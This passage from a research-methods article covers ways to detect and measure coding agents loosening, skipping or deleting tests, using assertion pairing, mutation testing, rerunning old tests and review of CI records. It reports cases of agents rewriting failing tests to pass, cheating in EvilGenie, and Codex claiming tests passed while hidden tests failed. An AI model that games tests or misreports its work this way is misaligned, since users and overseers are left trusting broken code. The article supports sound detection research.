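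Some edits change the wording of an assertion but not its meaning. *PyNose* (2021), which presents a tool for finding poorly designed Python tests, identifies eight patterns in which developers switched to a more suitable assertion function without changing the logic. For example, they replaced `assertFalse(X == Y)` with `assertNotEqual(X, Y)`. The detector should convert such variants to a common form first, or it will report many harmless edits.

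An assertion can also get weaker while its function name stays the same. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) classes `assertTrue(x > 5)` as strong and `assertTrue(variable)` as weak, so its classifier inspects the argument as well as the name.

Once it has paired the assertions, the detector applies exact rules where it can, such as those for tolerances and exception types. For other pairs, it can use rough levels of strength:

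| Level | What the assertion checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An exact value | `total == 180` |
| 3 | A range | `170 < total < 190` |
| 2 | A type, or part of the content | `isinstance(total, int)` |
| 1 | That something exists | `total is not None` |
| 0 | Nothing, beyond running without an error | No assertion |

The detector flags any assertion that moves down a level or disappears, unless the remaining assertions already imply it. The levels are only approximate because they rank some pairs of assertions that the ordering leaves unranked. For example, Python treats 180.0 as equal to 180, so 180.0 passes the level 4 check in the table but fails the level 2 check, and neither check is strictly looser than the other. To rank all oracles, Staats and colleagues compare how likely each is to catch a fault on a randomly chosen test, and the levels are a guess at that likelihood.

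### One test with three edits

Suppose a shop's discount function wrongly subtracts 10 instead of ten percent. A test of the checkout fails, and an agent edits three of its assertions:

```diff
 def test_checkout(self):
     receipt = checkout(price=200, percent=10, code="SAVE10")
-    self.assertEqual(receipt.total, 180)
-    self.assertEqual(receipt.saving, 20)
-    self.assertTrue("SAVE10" in receipt.codes)
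+    self.assertIn("SAVE10", receipt.codes)
+    self.assertIsNotNone(receipt.total)
+    self.assertEqual(receipt.saving, 10)
```

Both versions have three assertions, so counting them shows no change. Pairing them by position would compare the total with the discount codes. Pairing them by what they check gives a more useful result:

| What the assertion checks | Old version accepts | New version accepts | Detector's decision |
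|---|---|---|---|
| `receipt.codes` | Anything containing SAVE10 | Anything containing SAVE10 | Ignore: same check |
| `receipt.total` | 180 | Anything except `None` | Flag: level 4 to level 1 |
| `receipt.saving` | 20 | 10 | List as a conflict |

The change to `receipt.saving` would be correct if the shop had switched to a flat discount of 10. But the new policy wouldn't justify the change to `receipt.total`, because the agent could have written 190. When the intended behaviour changes, a test can usually check the new exact value. If the test now checks only that a value exists, the change needs some other explanation, such as a value that now varies between runs.

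Conflicts belong on a separate list because many of them are legitimate, as the Defects4J study of tests around real bug fixes showed.

### How well such a detector might work

No published study appears to have measured how accurately an assertion-pairing detector finds loosening in agents' commits. An experiment on a related problem suggests that access to the old test helps a great deal. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) had models look for conflicts between the description of a coding task and deliberately corrupted tests. The models translated the description and the tests separately into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the system then checked whether the translations agreed. The best model detected 72.8% of the conflicts without seeing the original tests. Adding the original tests raised detection by 17 to 25 percentage points across the models. A repository's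 history normally contains both versions of a test, so a detector for loosening should have the same advantage.

Tools that check a single version of a test can also help if a researcher runs them on both the old and new versions. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, uses a linter (a program that checks source code against fixed rules) to flag tests that check only whether a program exited successfully, accept either of two outputs, look for a very short piece of text, or catch and ignore their own failures. A warning that appears only for the new version suggests loosening. Comparing warnings would catch an agent that leaves `assert total == 180` intact but wraps it in code that ignores the failure, a change that simple pairing would miss.

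Another edit that pairing could miss replaces a fixed expected value with one that comes from the code under test:

```diff
-    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
+    assert discount(200, 10) == 200 - reduction(200, 10)
```

This is still an equality, so it stays at level 4. But if `discount` uses `reduction`, a bug in `reduction` changes both sides equally and the test passes. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this problem in an air traffic control simulator. One test measured the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that waiting aircraft fly. A deliberate error made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test's tolerance was 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty turn-radius function. When Canedo replaced the calculated value with one based on published procedure, the test caught 8 more of 46 deliberate errors.

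These results come from one system and one author, but they show that an exact comparison can be nearly worthless. Canedo also checked the rules of several existing tools and found none that detects the problem. A detector could catch at least some cases by checking whether the function calls in a new expected value lead back to the code under test.

Researchers could avoid pairing altogether by counting only the modified tests that lost every assertion, but this would find only the most extreme loosening.

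### Weak assertions in agents' patches

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) reports that 80.2% of agents' patches to test files contain weak assertions or none at all. This figure does not measure how often agents loosen assertions. It covers 86,156 patches from the curated part of AIDev, where an agent's changes to the same test file across several commits of a pull request count as one patch.

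A program then searched the lines that each patch added for common assertion patterns and put the patch into one of eight categories:

| Category | Strength | What the added lines contain |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Weak | No assertion |
| W2 | Weak | Only checks that something exists |
| W3 | Weak | Only true-or-false checks that compare no value |
| W4 | Weak | Only checks on calls to mocks |
| W5 | Weak | Only comparisons with a snapshot |
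| S1 | Strong | A comparison with a value |
| S2 | Strong | A check on an error, a type or part of the content |
| S3 | Strong | Two or more kinds of strong check |

Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 384 patches and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. The program's category matched the human label for 86.7% of the sample, so it got about 51 patches wrong. Across the full dataset, 11.3% of patches were in S1 and 5.7% in S3, which leaves about 2.8% for S2. Counting mocks and snapshots (W4 and W5) as strong would lower the weak share by less than one percentage point.

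The study describes what agents add to test files, and its categories don't show whether an edit loosened anything. By the published definitions, four possible edits to an existing test would fall into these categories:

| Edit | Category | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a comment above `assert total == 180` | W1 | None |
| Deletes `assert total == 180` | W1 | Looser |
| Changes `total == 180` to `total > 0` | S1 | Looser |
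| Changes `total == 180` to `total == 190` | S1 | Conflicts with the old version |

A harmless comment and a deleted assertion both count as weak, while two edits that could hide the bug count as strong. Much of the 80.2% may come from patches to files that already contained good assertions, where the agent only changed an import or some test data. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Joining the commits also hides some removals, because an assertion the agent added in one commit and deleted in a later one still appears among the added lines.

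Banik and colleagues report newly created files separately to deal with existing assertions. The share of these files with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These figures are better evidence about how agents write tests, and the low figure for Codex is a concern. But they can't show whether agents loosen assertions, because a new file has no earlier version to loosen.

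The study also shows that maintainers often accept weak tests. They merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose test patches were all weak, compared with 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong check. The pull requests with strong checks were much larger, and after adjustment for size, agent, task and other factors, their odds of being merged were 1.28 times those of the weak group. Even so, the high merge rate for weak tests is another reason not to treat a merge as proof that a reviewer approved of what the assertions check.

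Jhanglani and colleagues examined complete Python test files from AIDev pull requests and classed 85.37% of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of people's. This looks like the opposite of Banik and colleagues' result, but the two studies largely measure different things. Banik and colleagues classify patches, and a patch that adds no assertion counts as weak. Code without assertions doesn't affect Jhanglani and colleagues' percentage, which also includes assertions that were in the file before the agent's changes.

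The small gap between agents and people in this second study is uncertain too. The classifier couldn't categorize 11.58% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of the human ones, and that difference is larger than the gap itself. Neither study compares the same test before and after a change, so neither measures how often assertions are loosened.

### Mocks in agents' test commits

Agents add mocks more often than people do, and replacing a real object with a mock can remove part of what a test checks. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that had agent configuration files. They identified 48,563 agent commits by author and co-author names. Of these, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the other commits.

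To find mocks, the study extracted names from the changed lines of test files and looked for words such as "mock", "stub", "spy" and "fake". It flagged a commit if such a name appeared in the added lines but not in the removed ones. In a manual check of 100 flagged commits, 94 had been flagged correctly.

| Comparison | Agent test commits that add mocks | Other test commits that add mocks |
|---|---|---|
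| All repositories | 36% | 26% |
| 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits (median) | 36% | 28% |
| 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits (median) | 27% | 24% |

The overall difference is ten percentage points, but part of it probably reflects which projects use agents most. Comparisons within the same repository give smaller differences. Hora and Robbes measured these differences with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 or −1 when they don't overlap at all. The delta was 0.252 in the repositories with more agent activity, a small effect, and only 0.002 in those with less. The comparison group probably includes some unmarked agent commits, which may hide part of the true difference.

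Agents' heavier use of mocks is some reason to worry about the quality of their tests. A test with a mock shows that the code works with the real object only if the mock behaves like that object, and the two can start to behave differently as the project changes. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier for an agent to generate but less effective at checking how real components work together.

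Their figures don't show that agents use mocks to hide failures, because the method counts new mock names in both new and existing tests, and a new test with a mock removes nothing from the suite. Many mocks are also good practice, such as one that avoids calling a paid web service on every test run. To find possible loosening, a detector would have to look for existing tests in which a mock replaced a real object, as in the price list example. The most suspicious case is a mock of the function under test, because the test then checks only the value the agent put into the mock.

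A project's instructions can help a reader judge these edits. For example, the browser-use project tells agents to mock nothing in tests except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, and two did not seem to fall under the exception.

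## Confirming a suspected case

A detector can show that an agent deleted, skipped or loosened a test, but many such edits are harmless. A researcher can check whether a flagged change is tampering by running the old tests on the new code, planting small errors in the code to see which ones each version of the test suite catches, or reading the change and the discussion around it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
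|---|---|---|---|
| Running the old tests on the new code | The edit hid a failure | Whether the failure was a bug or an intended change | A working build and several test runs |
| Planting small errors (mutation testing) | The new suite misses an error that the old one caught | Whether the loss was justified | One test run per planted error for each suite |
| Reading | Whether the project wanted the change, and sometimes whether the user allowed it | Anything that nobody wrote down | Two readers' time, or a model judge and a check on its accuracy |

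Suppose a shop's discount function works, except that a discount of more than 100% gives a negative price. Someone opens an issue titled "Discounted price must never go below zero", and an agent submits this change with the message "Clamp price at zero and update test":

```diff
 def discount(price, percent):
-    return price - price * percent / 100
+    return max(price - percent, 0)

 def test_discount():
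-    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
+    assert discount(200, 10) > 0
```

A detector would flag the assertion because the edit changed it from checking an exact value to checking only a range. But the edit looks plausible, since a test for a positive price seems to fit the issue.

### Running the old tests on the new code

The researcher restores the old tests in the agent's version of the project. In the example, this reveals a failure that the agent's edit had hidden, because the old test expects 180 and the new function returns 190.

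The first of two ways to build this mixed version is to take the final version of a pull request and reverse only its changes to test files. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. They ran the suite with and without the agents' test changes on 669 merged pull requests to measure how much code the agents' tests covered. The same set-up could be used to search for hidden failures by comparing which tests failed in the two runs.

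*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a mixed version of the code by taking the version before a commit and applying everything in the commit except the changes to test files. This mixed version includes any new build settings, which the new code may need. A study of tampering would have to inspect those settings separately, because one of them might stop the failing test from running.

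The researcher should also run the old test on the old code, as Pinto and colleagues did in their study of Java releases. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| Old test on old code | Old test on new code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The change broke the behaviour or deliberately altered it |
| Fails | Fails | The agent left an existing failure in place |
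| Fails | Passes | The agent fixed the problem and had no need to edit the test |
| Passes | Passes | The edit hid no failure |

Running the old version of each modified test on the new program rules out most edits. Of the 5,111 modified tests that Pinto and colleagues found, 3,990 (78%) had old versions that still passed. Developers had repaired the other 1,121, and they changed only assertions in 111 of those. Those 111, about 2% of all the modified tests, look most like tampering, so a researcher who ran the old tests first would have far fewer changes to read.

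A failing old test is still weak evidence of tampering, because intended changes often break tests. Shang and colleagues collected 314 commits by developers of ten Java projects, and in 172 of them (55%) at least one old test stopped compiling or failed. They selected commits that changed both code and tests with a measurable effect, so the share among ordinary commits is probably lower. In one of the 314, developers of jsoup, a library for processing web pages, corrected how it indents output. Tests that expected the old layout failed, and the developers updated them. Running the old tests gives the same result for this legitimate update as for the discount example.

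A passing old test can be misleading too. One jsoup test kept passing after the layout changed because it stripped line breaks before comparing the text. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of 1,664 merged Python pull requests. If the old tests pass on such a pull request, the agent hid no failure by editing them, but its code may still be wrong.

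### Planting small errors

Mutation testing measures which errors a test suite can catch. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small error such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails. In *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring*, Parsai, Murgia and colleagues (2015) proposed running mutation testing before and after an edit to the tests, with the production code unchanged, to see whether the edit changed what the tests check.

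They demonstrated the idea on a small payroll program. The original test required a manager's pay to be at least 2,500. When they split it into three tests, they deliberately included a copying mistake that lowered the figure to 1,500. All the tests still passed and still covered 100% of the code, but the old version had killed one of two mutants and the new version killed neither.

In the discount example, the researcher can plant errors in the old code, where both versions of the test pass:

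| Planted error in `price - price * percent / 100` | Result for 200 and 10 | Old test (`== 180`) | New test (`> 0`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-` becomes `+` | 220 | Fails | Passes |
| `*` becomes `/` | 199.8 | Fails | Passes |
| `/` becomes `*` | −199,800 | Fails | Fails |

The old test catches all three errors and the new one catches only the last. Each error that only the old suite catches proves that the edit weakened it. If *D* is the set of mutants that a suite kills, the evidence of weakening is

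$$L = D_{\text{before}} \setminus D_{\text{after}}$$

The researcher should look at *L* itself, because the total stays the same if the new suite misses two errors the old one caught and catches two the old one missed. An empty *L* doesn't prove that the suite is as strong as before, since the tool tries only certain kinds of error. The tool Parsai and colleagues used tried nine kinds, all changes to operators.

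The method also needs a version of the code that passes both suites. One usually exists when the agent loosened, skipped or deleted a test, because the edited suite still accepts the old code. No such version exists when the agent changed an expected value. If the agent had replaced 180 with 190, the old test would pass only on the old code and the new test only on the new code. A similar problem arises if the test was already failing when the agent began, although someone else may later fix the code and so provide a version that works.

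Bhatta and colleagues applied mutation testing to 369 tests that had passed just before developers deleted them. For 66 of these tests, removal lowered the mutation score, by a median of 12% and at most 26%. The drops are evidence that the deletions weakened the test suites, but they don't show whether any deletion also hid a failure, because the researchers did not run the deleted tests on the new code.

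Running time limits how widely researchers can use the method. With 500 planted errors and a suite that takes two minutes, comparing two versions takes about 33 hours. Planting errors only in the functions that the edited test calls, and running only the tests that reach them, would greatly reduce that time.

### Reading the change

The researcher now knows that the agent's edit hid a failure and weakened the discount test, but still has to check whether anyone asked for the new behaviour. The request in the issue is for a minimum price of zero, with no mention of replacing percentages with fixed amounts. The function's second argument is also still called `percent`. The researcher can reasonably conclude that the new code is wrong and that nothing justifies the weaker test. The commit doesn't show whether the user allowed the edit, but there is no sign of permission in the issue.

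An issue written before the agent started is good evidence of the intended behavior. The commit message and pull request description are weaker evidence, because the agent may have written them after the test failed. An agent that writes "Switch to fixed discounts" could be recording the user's decision or excusing a bug. Review comments help only if the reviewer discusses the test.

Language models can do some of this reading. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that looks for unintended changes in pull requests. Testora builds the project before and after the change, has a model write tests for the modified functions, and runs them on both versions. If the outputs differ, a model uses the title, description and commit messages to classify the difference as intended or unintended. In one case, a pull request to the scientific library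 SciPy was supposed to add support for another kind of array, but it also changed a function's result from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The model classified this difference as unintended, and the developers had merged the pull request without noticing it.

A failing old test, like a difference in output found by Testora, may reflect an intended or an unintended change, so Testora's accuracy is a useful guide. Its model was right about 58% of the differences it classified as unintended, and it found 60% of all the unintended differences. That is accurate enough to choose cases for people to read, but not to confirm them. The model cost only $0.003 per pull request, and a stronger one might well do better. Testora took an average of 12.3 minutes per pull request.

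An unintended change may be an improvement. Of the 30 pull requests Pradel found with unintended changes, 11 had fixed a bug by accident. If an old test fails because it expected the buggy result, correcting the test is legitimate even though nobody planned the fix.

A model judging a test edit should have both versions of the test, the code change, the issue and the results of running the old tests. In EvilGenie, the judges were given the problem and the submitted solution but not the test cases. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cases of cheating, both involving a faulty test case it could not see. Gabor and colleagues also warn that contest problems are probably easier to judge than large projects. They compare their false alarm rate of 1% with 4.6% in METR's study of GPT-5, which used more complex tasks. The miss rate was 16.7% in both.

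### Agreement between readers

Two people should label each case separately before discussing it. They should record whether the edit weakened the test suite, whether anything justified it and whether the user authorised it, and they can answer "cannot tell" to any of these. They should not know whether an agent or a person made the change, since someone who expects agents to cheat may read an ambiguous edit less charitably. This means removing account names, branch names and co-author lines, although the writing style may still reveal an agent.

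The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers label 100 flagged changes. Both call 10 of them tampering, both clear 80, and each calls five tampering that the other clears. They agree on 90%, but each reader calls 15% of the changes tampering, so they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, by chance alone. Kappa is therefore only 0.61. When most flagged changes are innocent, two readers can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree on many of the suspected cases, in this example 10 of the 20 that at least one reader called tampering.

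Published figures for agreement between reviewers come mostly from easier questions than whether a weakened test was justified. Two members of Bhatta and colleagues' team labelled 27,641 apparent test deletions, at nearly 700 a day, and reached a kappa of 0.85. They had to decide whether a developer had deleted a test or only moved or restructured it, which the code normally shows. Deciding whether a weaker test was justified requires more reading and judgement, so agreement would probably be lower. A high kappa also doesn't make the labels correct, since two reviewers can believe the same misleading commit message.

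The readers should also label some unflagged changes. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* initially relied on an automatic search to choose which of the agents' messages to read. When its author went back to messages the search had missed, he found many more relevant ones. For example, the search had flagged only 7 of the 28 messages he finally counted as asking for confirmation before a destructive action. He was the only reader, so the study has no measure of agreement for these labels.

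### An experiment with 101 removed assertions

The same study allows a rare comparison of removed lines with the results of running the original tests. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked through 504 steps on small web applications. An automatic screen flagged a step if the agent removed an assertion from an existing test file, added a skip marker, or produced a version that passed its own tests but failed the project's original tests.

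| Agent | Steps | Steps that edited test files | Steps the screen flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 180 | 177 | 15 |
| Codex | 108 | 108 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 108 | 107 | 13 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 108 | 53 | 5 |
| All | 504 | 445 | 45 |

All 45 flags were for removed assertions, 101 lines in total. The agents added no skip markers, and the agent's version of the tests never passed in a step where the original tests failed. Counting edited test files would have marked 88% of the steps as suspicious, and counting removed assertions would have marked 9%, but running the tests revealed no hidden failure in any of them. Ranking agents by removed assertions would have made Gemini CLI look more than twice as bad as OpenCode. Line counts are useful for choosing which changes to check, but they are poor estimates of how often agents tamper.

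The result doesn't show that all 101 removals were harmless. An assertion that still passes may be the only check on some behaviour, in which case removing it weakens the suite without hiding a failure. Finding such cases would take mutation testing or a careful reading of each edit. The result also doesn't show that the agents' code was right. In 11 steps, Codex reported that it had finished and that its tests passed, but its code failed more than half of the study's hidden tests. It had added a requirement that wasn't in the tasks because it followed a line in the study's rules file, a page of standing instructions for the agents. The hidden tests checked the tasks as written, so they failed, while the original tests still passed.

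The experiment is also weak evidence about deployed use. Each application's main file had only 57 to 123 lines, and the tasks called for new tests. Without the rules file, the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests by the final step, so they can't often have been stuck on a test they were unable to pass honestly, which is when tampering is most likely. If the 504 steps had been independent, finding no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The steps came from 168 sequences of three, so the experiment can't exclude somewhat higher rates, even on tasks this easy.

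### Projects that no longer run

Execution and mutation testing both need a project that builds, and many old versions don't. Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and Gortázar (2024), in *Testing the past*, found that building from source was the main obstacle to running tests on past versions of Java projects, although some projects still ran for most of their history. Studies of agents' pull requests have had mixed success:

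| Study | Language | Repositories tried | Repositories that built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milanese and colleagues | Java | 391 | 95 (24%) |
| Dipongkor and colleagues | Java | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Dipongkor and colleagues | Python | 55 | 34 (62%) |

Dipongkor and colleagues tried only repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, which may partly explain their higher success rate. Mutation tools can also fail even when the tests run. The tool that Bhatta and colleagues used did not run on the versions containing 149 of their 518 passing tests.

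Some versions of a project never compiled, while others compiled at the time but depend on a library that is no longer available. Tufano, Palomba and colleagues make this distinction in *There and back again*, a study of 219,395 versions of 100 Java projects. A researcher can sometimes get the second kind to compile by finding an old copy of the library, but searching by hand is slow.

A missing library can also produce a wrong result without stopping the build. The old test may fail because the library is absent, and the researcher may mistake this for a failure that the agent hid. Running the old test on the old code in the same environment catches most of these errors, because the test will fail there too. If the agent's task was to fix a test that was already failing, the researcher has to read the error message to tell a missing library from the original bug.

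Flaky tests cause similar false confirmations. Suppose a test fails at random 30% of the time. If the researcher runs it once on the old code and once on the new, it has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of passing and then failing, as though the agent's code had broken it. Requiring three passes on the old code and three failures on the new reduces the chance to 0.9%. Testora likewise reruns its tests and discards any difference that disappears.

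The larger danger is that projects that build may have a different rate of tampering from those that don't. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 changes, of which 300 are in projects that build, and checks confirm 15 of those 300 as tampering. That gives an estimate of 5%, but the overall rate would be 8.5% if 10% of the other 700 were tampering, and 2.9% if 2% were. With no information about the 700, the overall rate could be anything from 1.5% to 71.5%.

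The direction of the bias is unclear. Projects that still build may have more careful maintainers, which would discourage tampering, but they may also have more tests, which gives an agent more chances to run into a failing one. Filters that researchers apply for good technical reasons can worsen the bias. Shang and colleagues, for instance, excluded commits in projects where unrelated tests were already failing. This makes sense for a benchmark, but a deployed agent that has to get the whole suite to pass might be especially likely to tamper in those projects.

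Researchers can reduce the problem by having readers judge a random sample of flagged changes from projects that don't build. The readers should also judge a sample from projects that do build, using the same instructions and without seeing the execution results. Comparing their verdicts with those results would show how often reading alone gives the wrong verdict, and so how far to trust it for projects that don't build.

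## From flagged changes to a rate

To calculate a rate, a researcher who has confirmed 80 cases of tampering also needs to know how many changes the search covered and how many cases the detector missed. The researcher has to choose the denominator first, because the same behaviour can look rare or common depending on what they count.

### Five rates from one dataset

Suppose a researcher knows everything that happened in 10,000 agent-supported pull requests, 20 from each of 500 repositories. The pull requests contain 30,000 commits, and the agents changed, skipped or deleted 25,000 existing tests. An existing test failed while the agent was working in 1,250 of the pull requests, and each of these pull requests counts here as one opportunity to tamper. The agent tampered with at least one test in 100 of them.

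| Rate per | With tampering | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 120 | 30,000 | 0.4% |
| Pull request | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Existing test that an agent changed | 300 | 25,000 | 1.2% |
| Repository | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| Opportunity | 100 | 1,250 | 8% |

All five rates are correct, and the highest is 20 times the lowest.

The commit rate depends heavily on working habits. If every project squashed its pull requests, the same work would produce 10,000 commits, 100 of them with tampering, and the rate would rise from 0.4% to 1% even though the agents' behavior had not changed.

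A few large edits can dominate the rate per changed test, as with counts of deleted tests. One more pull request that wrongly skipped 500 tests would raise the rate per changed test from 1.2% to 3.1% but would barely change the rate per pull request. Milanese and colleagues found a similar skew in real data. Agent-supported pull requests modified 57,858 existing tests, of which 458 (0.79%) lost all their own assertions and other explicit checks. Most of the pull requests had no such tests, but a few had many. Some of the losses may be harmless, because a developer or agent can move checks into a helper method.

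The repository rate mostly reflects how much work agents do in each project. If each agent pull request had an independent 1% chance of tampering, a repository with 20 such pull requests would have an 18% chance of at least one case, and a repository with 200 would have an 87% chance.

The rate per pull request is probably the most useful to maintainers, because they review and accept pull requests. But it depends on the mix of work, and many agent pull requests change no existing test. Dipongkor and colleagues found that 50.4% of agents' pull requests that changed code under test included no test changes. In Milanese and colleagues' data, only about 22% of agent-supported pull requests modified an existing test that their tool could compare across versions.

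### For and against the opportunity rate

The opportunity rate is the *p* in the earlier formula *f* = *q* × *p*. Here *q* is 12.5%, *p* is 8% and their product is the pull request rate of 1%. Separating the two matters when agents do different work. Suppose two agents produced the invented dataset between them:

| Agent | Pull requests | Opportunities | Cases | Rate per pull request | Rate per opportunity |
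|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 250 | 40 | 0.8% | 16% |
| B | 5,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 1.2% | 6% |

Agent A has the lower rate per pull request only because it rarely encounters a failing test. When it does, it tampers nearly three times as often as agent B. Understanding how the agents behave, or predicting what would happen if A took on harder work, requires the last column.

That column can mislead on its own. A careless agent that breaks many tests and repairs most of them creates extra opportunities, which lowers its opportunity rate even though its users still receive many weakened tests. Opportunities also differ in difficulty, so an agent that meets mostly simple failures will look better than one that meets tests it can't honestly pass. The rate excludes tampering with tests that were already passing. It also needs a rule for counting opportunities, since an agent may run the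 same failing test repeatedly before it passes. Counting one opportunity per pull request is crude, but the count is hard to inflate.

The practical objection is more serious, because public data can supply the opportunity rate for only some pull requests. Git doesn't record test failures, and an agent usually runs tests on its own machine before it commits anything. The opportunity rate is still the right answer to the behavioural question.

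### What continuous integration records

When an agent pushes a commit and the continuous integration service reports a failed test, the failure is recorded publicly, and a researcher can see whether the next commit changed the code or the test. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a pull request in which a developer asked Copilot to migrate some user interface tests. The checks failed, Copilot said it had fixed them, and they failed again. After several more attempts, Copilot changed the tests to match what the component did, and the run passed. The developer merged the work with two integration checks still failing. This doesn't prove tampering, because the task was to change those tests, but it shows that the agent had an opportunity to tamper and how it responded.

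Researchers can collect such records in bulk. Ghaleb obtained 99,930 workflow runs for 31,048 agent pull requests, and about 75% of the runs succeeded. Using the same source dataset, AIDev, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, analysed 61,837 runs. The two studies rank the agents very differently:

| Agent | Successful runs, Shah and colleagues | Runs counted | Successful runs, Ghaleb (no workflow files changed) |
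|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 94.4% | 180 | 64.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 93.3% | 14,179 | 68.8% |
| Devin | 77.4% | 43,852 | 81.3% |
| Cursor | 72.4% | 3,031 | 79.1% |
| Claude Code | 64.9% | 37 | 72.4% |

Codex has the best record in one study and the worst in the other. Shah and colleagues counted only runs that the agent itself triggered and that ended in success or failure. That left 180 runs for Codex, even though it has more pull requests in AIDev than all the other agents combined. This is probably because Codex works through the developer's account, so GitHub attributes most of its runs to a person. A study that counted failed runs as opportunities to tamper with tests would have the same problem.

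A run can also fail without a test failing. In another of Cynthia and colleagues' examples, Copilot's change worked but failed a code formatting check. The researcher has to open the log, find which test failed and confirm that it existed before the agent started. Some pull requests have no log. Among agent pull requests that the same developer had assigned and merged, Cynthia and colleagues found no checks for 19.1% of those handled by less active contributors and 11.2% of those handled by core developers.

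Reading only the final result loses more information. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) recorded the checks on each pull request's last commit. That suits a study of why maintainers reject agents' work, but a test that failed on an earlier commit and passed after an edit would appear only as a pass.

The worst gap in the public record is that tampering keeps failures out of it. If an agent loosens a test before its first push, the record shows no failed run, although it does show one when an agent pushes broken code and then repairs it honestly. Suppose the record shows 500 of the 1,250 opportunities in the invented dataset, and 20 of the 100 tampering cases followed one of those 500 failures. Dividing all 100 cases by 500 gives 20%, which is far too high because the numerator should include only the 20 cases that followed a recorded failure. Dividing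 20 by 500 gives 4%, which is a valid rate for failures that reached continuous integration but only half the true overall rate of 8%.

Running the old tests on the final code recovers some unrecorded failures, but not those the agent resolved by fixing the code. A rate based only on the recovered failures would therefore leave out many honest fixes and be too high.

Companies can do better with their own records. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes a repair agent at Google that the company's test system triggered on 2,567,829 changes with failing tests. Filters removed 1,785,955 of them, and the agent attempted to fix the other 781,874. Most of these failures came from people's changes, so they can't be the denominator for a rate of tampering by coding agents, but a company that logs failures on this scale could count its agents' opportunities to tamper in the same way. It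 would also need to keep the agents' instructions, because they can authorise some edits that look suspicious in a diff. Google's prompt, for example, includes updating expected values in tests as something a fix might involve.

### What merged history hides

Many studies examine only merged pull requests. Milanese and colleagues did so because merged work shows what projects accept, and because their analyses compare the repository before and after the merge. But the merge is a late point at which to study how agents behave, because by then the agent, the reviewer and the maintainer have all had a chance to change or discard the work.

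When a project squashes a pull request, GitHub often keeps the original commits with it, so researchers should collect them there. But the amount of visible history still differs between agents. Haque and colleagues found that test files in the first version of a pull request changed again later in 45% of cases for Copilot, 39% for Cursor, 34% for Claude Code and only 4% for Codex. Copilot often opens a pull request early and continues working in it, whereas Codex tends to open one after it has finished. A search for suspicious intermediate edits would therefore cover much more of Copilot's work than of Codex's.

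Review can remove tampering before the merge. If a reviewer restores a deleted assertion, the merged diff no longer shows the deletion. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 45.1% of the merged ones had changed since submission. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers added their own commits to about 24% of merged agent pull requests. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, found at least one commit that reverted earlier work in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests, from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. These commits are worth reading because some may undo a bad test edit. The low figure for Codex may again reflect how little of its work takes place in public.

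Excluding rejected pull requests loses more data. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers had merged 71.48% of AIDev's 33,596 curated pull requests, so a merged-only sample drops more than a quarter of them. It also changes the mix of agents, because it drops 17% of Codex's pull requests and 57% of Copilot's.

Many of the rejected pull requests have failing tests. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 and attributed 99 rejections to failed builds or tests. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 unmerged bug fixes and found test failures among the two most common reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) puts build and test failures at only 6.9%. The three studies draw on the same dataset but use different samples and categories, so their percentages aren't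 directly comparable. All three include cases where an agent left a failure visible rather than hiding it by tampering with tests.

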